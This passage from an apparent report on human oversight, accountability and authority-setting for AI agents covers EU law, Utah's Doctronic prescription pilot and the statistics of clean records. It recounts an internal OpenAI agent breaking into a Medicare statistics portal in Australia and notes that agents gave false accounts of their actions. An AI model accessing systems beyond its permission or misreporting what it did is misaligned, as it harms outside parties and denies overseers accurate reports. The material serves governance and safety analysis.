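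The court didn't set a percentage for "strongly". Like approval rates, the share of cases in which the shop's staff follow an outside company's fraud score wouldn't show whether they defer to it. Refusing to refund a $40 kettle probably doesn't affect a customer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but closing their account or reporting them to a fraud database that other shops use might.

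### Oversight duties in the AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act require human oversight only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring.

Article 14 deals with design, which is mainly the developer's job. A system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 covers the deploying organisation, which must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

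Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *Response to Consultation*, a submission on AI in finance by the software vendor GOLDAi, lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The amendment has been in force since July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so for now accountability depends more on it.

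The refund agent probably isn't high-risk. A coordinating agent could be, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or that evaluate their performance. A shop could end up with a high-risk system without noticing if its agent started giving urgent parcels to whichever warehouse worker had been fastest that week.

Naming an overseer with no time or power to intervene wouldn't satisfy Article 26. Article 14 does less to ensure that oversight works. It requires that people can remain aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't eliminate the bias.

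### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a person in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators thought it was shut while coolant escaped through it, and they took much of the blame.

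In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with her family within days, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They did charge the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. The software was also partly at fault. Federal investigators could explain the crash from the car's own data, which showed that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had failed to classify her correctly.

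The shop could do the same to an employee who has one minute to review each request and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Safety investigators sometimes ask whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same thing. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. If the shop tests its staff with planted errors and they do about as badly, disciplining whoever was on duty won't prevent the next bad approval.

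The person is sometimes at fault. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and listed this as the probable cause of the crash, along with failings in how Uber supervised its drivers. Some reviewers would stop paying attention if they were never held responsible. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often people take undeserved blame. But none of this excuses a company that gives someone an impossible job. It seems fair to hold reviewers responsible only for mistakes they had the information, time and authority to prevent.

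### Whether human review legitimises flawed systems

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. The policies ban solely automated decisions, stress that officials keep their discretion, or require human input to be "meaningful". Green compared what the policies expect with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask.

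If so, a rule requiring human review fails to help and also does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets officials blame the reviewer when the system goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence for public review before adoption.

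The 41 policies show what governments ask for. Green relies on other studies for the claim that people can't deliver it, and argues for the claim about legitimacy without measuring it. The experiments covered earlier mostly support the claim that people can't deliver what governments ask for, with exceptions. People improved on the AI's results when they were better at the task, and a clearer approval prompt more than halved the unsafe requests they let through. Since human review works under some conditions, the demand for evidence seems more useful than general pessimism about reviewers.

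Review also has a purpose besides accuracy. A customer whose refund the agent has refused can tell a person something that isn't in the file and get a reason in return. A person reviews these appeals one at a time, after a complaint, and doesn't have to stay alert through hundreds of prompts. Green's criticism therefore applies much more to routine sign-off than to appeals.

GOLDAi suggests putting human accountability where people can exercise it, in writing the rules and handling the cases the rules refer to them. The company's founder discloses a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it fits the evidence on approval gates. Under this approach, the people who write the rules have to answer for them by name.

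### OpenAI's Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts released to parliament, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds some later steps:

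| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
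| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber agency | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |

Identifying the responsible company was easy because OpenAI was the agent's developer, deployer and user. The delays came in detecting the incident and passing on the news. Apparently nobody knew about the incident for up to 54 days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before the Australian government did. The government took another nine days to tell its own leaders, partly because the notice had gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

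OpenAI has since explained that it wanted to give agencies a detailed account after its investigation, and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of the first disclosure inadequate, but called OpenAI's later engagement constructive. It also found that the government's own procedures were designed for malicious attacks, not to recognise an incident like this.

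OpenAI's email said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. It reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. These findings came from OpenAI's own review, so at first the agency had to take the company's word for much of this.

It is much less clear whether anyone will be held accountable. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

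Hacking offences typically require that someone meant to get in and knew they weren't allowed to, but nobody seems to have told the agent to break into anything. The government has accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company would be guilty if its model did harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Nobody would have to prove what the model or its makers intended. In the United States, Vogel reports, senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Both approaches leave courts to decide what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult while the methods for controlling agents are still changing.

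Australia also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting cyber incidents rapidly. This would address the 29-day reporting delay, but not the time taken to notice the incident, which was nearly twice as long. Such slow detection isn't unusual. Vogel cites a security firm's public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light and security controls detected only 11.

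### Records needed to reconstruct a decision

If a customer complains about a refund in March that the agent refused in January, the shop can't reconstruct the decision from the refusal email. It needs:

- the customer's messages, and the order data and warranty terms as they stood when the agent read them
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the permission rules in use that day
- the exact action the agent proposed, which rule or limit applied to it, and what the harness then executed
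- the chain of grants from the agent that acted back to the employee or owner who authorized the work
- who or what reviewed the action, what the reviewer saw, the answer, and how long it took
- confirmation from the payment or email service, and any later correction or complaint.

The shop can also keep the agent's own account of its reasons, but it should check that account, because agents gave false answers in the Replit and OpenAI incidents.

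GOLDAi distinguishes a log of what a model did from a record of why the organisation permitted it, and argues that an outsider should be able to replay that record. Replay works well for a rule such as "under $100, same card", which gives the same answer every time. If a language model judged the claim, running it again may give a different answer, so the shop has to save the original output too. For a human approval to count as a real decision, GOLDAi would require more than a name and a "yes" in a log. The reviewer's identity and authority must be established, the reviewer must have the relevant evidence and follow a set process, and the approval must leave a record that someone can review.

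The shop also has to keep the records long enough. The median time before an incident comes to light is 70 days, so a shop that deletes its logs after 30 days will have nothing left to examine in more than half of cases. The six months in Article 26 would be a better minimum. But the logs contain customers' messages and addresses, so keeping everything forever creates a privacy risk. The shop should also restrict who can read them.

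A company can lose its case because of poor records. Air Canada never showed the tribunal what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight and inferred that any evidence the airline had would not have helped it. Detailed records also let other people find mistakes, including a tribunal's. Rivers's decision lists every fare, fee and tax, and two of his sums are each off by $10 in the airline's favour. The damages should have been $670.88 on his own figures, instead of $650.88.

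## How organisations assign authority and widen it

An organisation usually has to decide what an agent may do before it has much experience with the agent. It can grant narrow authority at first and widen it later, but it needs a reason for the initial limits and a test for changing them.

### Granting authority by class of action

The shop can take these steps for each class of action, meaning actions similar enough to share a rule:

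1. List everything the agent's tools can do, including functions nobody plans to use.
2. Rate each action on four points: whether the shop can undo it, how much a mistake could cost, how sensitive the data is, and how it affects people outside the shop.
3. Choose whether the agent recommends, asks for approval, acts within limits or coordinates others.
4. Name one person who answers for the grant.
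5. Set a date on which the grant lapses.
6. Write down what evidence would widen the grant and what would narrow it.

The worst of the four ratings should usually determine the mode. An email costs almost nothing to send, but that doesn't offset the harm if it contains another customer's address.

For four of the refund agent's actions, the result might look like this:

| | Refund up to $100, original card | Refund above $100, original card | Refusal | Email in the agent's own words |
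|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the shop undo it? | Yes, during an overnight hold | Yes, during an overnight hold | Usually, if the customer objects | No |
| Cost of a mistake | Up to $100 | Up to $2,000 | A lost customer | A false promise or a privacy breach |
| Sensitive data | Little | Little | Little | Possibly another customer's details |
| Outside effect | Customer receives money | Customer receives money | Customer may go without money the shop owes | Customer may rely on it |
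| Mode | Acts within limits | Asks for approval | Recommends | Asks for approval |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Finance manager | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |
| Lapses after | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days | 30 days |
| Widen | Raise the daily cap if honest claims keep reaching it | Let the agent pay up to $200 alone if it gets under 1% of those refunds wrong | Let the agent send approved refusals if audits find under 1% wrong | Turn common replies into templates |
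| Narrow | Four or more wrong in a weekly sample of 50 | Employees miss over a fifth of planted errors | Customers win over a tenth of appeals | One leaked address |

The figures are illustrative, but the shop can check whether they are reasonable. If the agent's error rate on small refunds stays at 2%, a weekly sample of 50 will contain four or more errors about once a year by chance. If the rate rises to 10%, it will contain that many in about three weeks out of four.

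Employees would test the agent on refunds between $100 and $200 by deciding each one before seeing the agent's proposal. If the agent made no errors in 299 refunds, the shop could rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. One error in 473 refunds or two in 628 would support the same conclusion. The shop has to choose the sample size beforehand, because adding refunds until the agent passes would give a bad agent several chances to pass.

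Refusals need audits because wrongly refused customers often don't complain. Without audits, an agent that refuses too many people could have an almost perfect record.

### What the published schemes decide

Some schemes grade a whole agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a third-party body issue certificates so that other developers and agents can see how independently an agent is designed to act. A certificate might help the shop decide whether to work with a courier's agent, but its autonomy level wouldn't show what that agent is allowed to spend or promise.

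Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts the agent in the top risk tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious risk. ARC also averages the scores, but the average can't change the tier, because any agent with an average above 1 already has a 2 or a 3 on at least one dimension. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would probably put the refund agent in the top tier whether its limit was $100 or $2,000. ARC is therefore more useful for finding the agents that need attention than for setting their limits.

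*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) is closer to the procedure above. It gives each security workflow a row that records how independently the AI may act, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what risk remains, and what reopens the decision. Each kind of action within a workflow gets its own level of autonomy. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message.

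Each row in Zeltser's matrix also has an expiry date. The matrix covers only workflows in which mistakes are costly or hard to reverse, so a shop might leave out $40 refunds, even though a thousand wrong ones would cost $40,000.

Ghanem deals more with what people should keep for themselves. The framework has five autonomy levels and three distinct human roles. Besides the power to halt the system, it reserves two functions for people: setting the specification that machines check against, and being accountable. It also includes a way to measure whether a reviewer shares the agent's blind spots:

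*coincident-failure ratio = share of the agent's own errors the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted errors it misses.*

To check whether a reviewer and an agent fail independently, an organisation can divide the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on planted errors. A ratio of 1 means that they do. For a reviewer that misses 60% of the agent's own errors but 17% of planted ones, the ratio is about 3.5, so good results on planted errors wouldn't justify widening the agent's authority.

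Singapore's official guidance is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The current version, 1.5, dates from May and was updated in June. The framework helps organisations decide whether a task suits an agent, and separates factors that make a failure worse from those that make one more likely. Access to outside systems counts as both, since an agent can leak data through them and attackers can use them to reach the agent. The framework also recommends that organisations monitor how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond.

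It includes accounts of live use, which the other schemes seem to lack. ARC has an illustrative example, Ghanem presents the main claims as hypotheses to test, and the certificates are only a proposal. In one of Singapore's case studies, the automation company Dayos scored every type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

- For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer. The person who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a selection of cases.
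- For 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix.
- For the remaining 10%, such as security changes, the agent does nothing.

Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates. It shows that a company can run such a scheme, but not that Dayos put each request in the right tier. For instance, Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer who changes it back can't undo whatever the impostor has already read.

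### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has granted an AI system authority in stages and published many of the documents. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask a chatbot from Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew a prescription. State law reserves that decision for licensed professionals, so the state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025.

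Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It sends complex cases and conflicting information to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

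The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs and supplements, including blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, birth control and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state has since removed one, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for its Medical Licensing Board. The system can't renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs, its co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

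Under the agreement, physicians review less as the pilot proceeds. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks each one afterwards. From then on, physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts differ from the agreement on both of the first two phases. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) repeats a report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. With nine classes on the list, that would be 2,250 reviews instead of the agreement's 250. Fierce Healthcare reports that the second phase will cover a 10% sample, or about 100 patients instead of the agreement's 1,000. This may be a mistake, or the plan may have changed, since the agreement lets the office's director approve changes in writing.

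Besides reaching 250 patients, Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before the first phase can end, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). But the agreement sets no threshold for safety. For example, it requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the system but doesn't specify what rate is sufficient. About seven months after the launch, physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

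Utah gave up certain enforcement actions against Doctronic and against clinicians who are involved only as the named prescriber. Everyone else keeps any right to sue. Doctronic is responsible for running and monitoring the system, and must protect the state agencies from claims that arise from it. The company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Health law professor Michelle Mello notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have dealt with few such claims so far.

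### Early results and criticism

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because second opinions could only raise it. Only disputed renewals got a second opinion, while those the first physician approved counted as appropriate without one. A second review of a random sample of approved renewals would show how often the first physician missed something. Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss an illness the patient hadn't mentioned.

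A patient's health record could provide an independent check. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to records. The state's slides list better record requirements among the improvements. The state has also started an independent evaluation.

After about three months of the Doctronic pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its public page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office rated the known disagreements between the system and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst, based on Doctronic's analysis. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

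Many of the objections concern how the state granted the authority. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the program's five overseers were AI specialists, and none were doctors. The state replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It has since set up a working group with the board.

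The state refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer in April, but critics are worried about the later phases, which it doesn't address. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

However, physicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and people who run out of medicine can become seriously ill. The system should be compared with ordinary renewals, including their mistakes and delays. The agreement doesn't require a comparison group, so the pilot may not show whether patients do better with the system.

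### What 250 clean cases prove

Suppose physicians found nothing harmful in the first 250 renewals. If each renewal independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.*

For large n, this is about 3/n. After 250 clean cases it is about 1.2%, which would mean 1,200 harmful renewals in every 100,000.

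| Cases with no harm | Highest rate of harm still plausible | Harmful cases per 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 45,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate of harm could be far lower, or even zero. But 250 cases are too few to distinguish a system that harms one patient in a million from one that harms one in 200.

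There is much less evidence about any particular drug. The list has 192 entries, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug. If five of them take a certain blood thinner without trouble, the first row of the table applies to that drug. Nobody would seriously expect a 45% rate of harm, but that confidence comes from what doctors already know about these drugs rather than from the pilot.

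The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every harmful renewal. If they notice only half, a harmful renewal rate of 2.4% is still plausible after 250 cases in which they found no harm. Some harm, such as a slow loss of kidney function, may appear only after the review.

Checking only a sample makes rare harm even harder to find. Suppose the system reaches the third phase, and each month it renews 10,000 prescriptions and makes 10 harmful decisions. A physician who checks a random 5% of its decisions would miss all 10 in about 60% of months.

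The shop has the same problem with privacy breaches. If a fault sends one email in 10,000 to the wrong customer, a test of 250 emails will find no misdirected emails 97.5% of the time. At 1,000 emails a day, the fault will then cause a breach about every ten days. The shop can widen the agent's authority based on its record where errors are common enough to measure and minor enough to recover from. For rare, serious harm, it needs a limit that works even if the record is misleading, such as a harness that accepts only the email address on the order.

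### How authority grows without a decision

An agent's authority can grow without anyone deciding to widen it. Suppose the shop raises the refund limit from $100 to $200 for the Christmas rush and forgets to lower it. By summer, requests have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a day. Without a daily cap, the most the agent could pay out on its own has risen from $100,000 to $400,000 a day.

Software updates can also widen an agent's authority in practice. A vendor may add a function to a tool the agent already has, or replace the model with one that makes fuller use of the same permissions. Habits such as approving prompts without reading them also shift decisions to the agent.

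Adjusting a system can also widen what it does. Doctronic's system declined to approve 28% of renewal requests itself, and reviewing physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those cases. The company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said it could "tune the system" to approve more. If the system approved all of that 31%, the share of requests it approves would rise from 72% to about 81% under the same agreement and drug list. This might well help patients, but physicians' 91% agreement with the old system would be weaker evidence about the new one, which would be approving the borderline cases.

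Mello warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role for it. Utah later authorized Legion Health to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce again required physicians to check the first 250 requests. By October, four companies had pilots and two health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The state has asked the Medical Licensing Board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. The state approves each pilot deliberately, but someone still has to consider their combined effects, because a patient might use two of them for drugs that interact.

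Some organisations have no baseline for measuring how an agent's authority grows. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 39% of organisations said they used generative AI for security work informally, without a policy.

An expiry date helps because the agent's authority shrinks if nobody acts. Utah's agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, and the state can end it at any time. The start date must also be clear. The agreement runs from signing, so its first term ended in late October 2026, but the Medical Licensing Board dates it to January 6, 2026, which would carry the term into January 2027.

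Owners can fall into renewing grants without reviewing them, just as people can with approval prompts. If 40 grants expire on the same day, their owner will probably renew them all. The shop could spread out the dates and give the owner a page for each grant, showing how often the agent used it, the audit results and what has changed since the last renewal. The owner can drop any permission the agent hasn't used. When a grant lapses, the agent should go back to asking for approval instead of stopping completely, so that nobody has to rush a renewal to keep refunds moving.

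Some changes need review before the next renewal date. If the vendor replaces the model a week after a renewal, the agent could keep its authority for nearly three months based on evidence about the old model. Zeltser's matrix therefore lists events that reopen a decision early, and Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change. For the shop, those events would include a new model, a new tool function, a sharp rise in requests or the grant's owner leaving.
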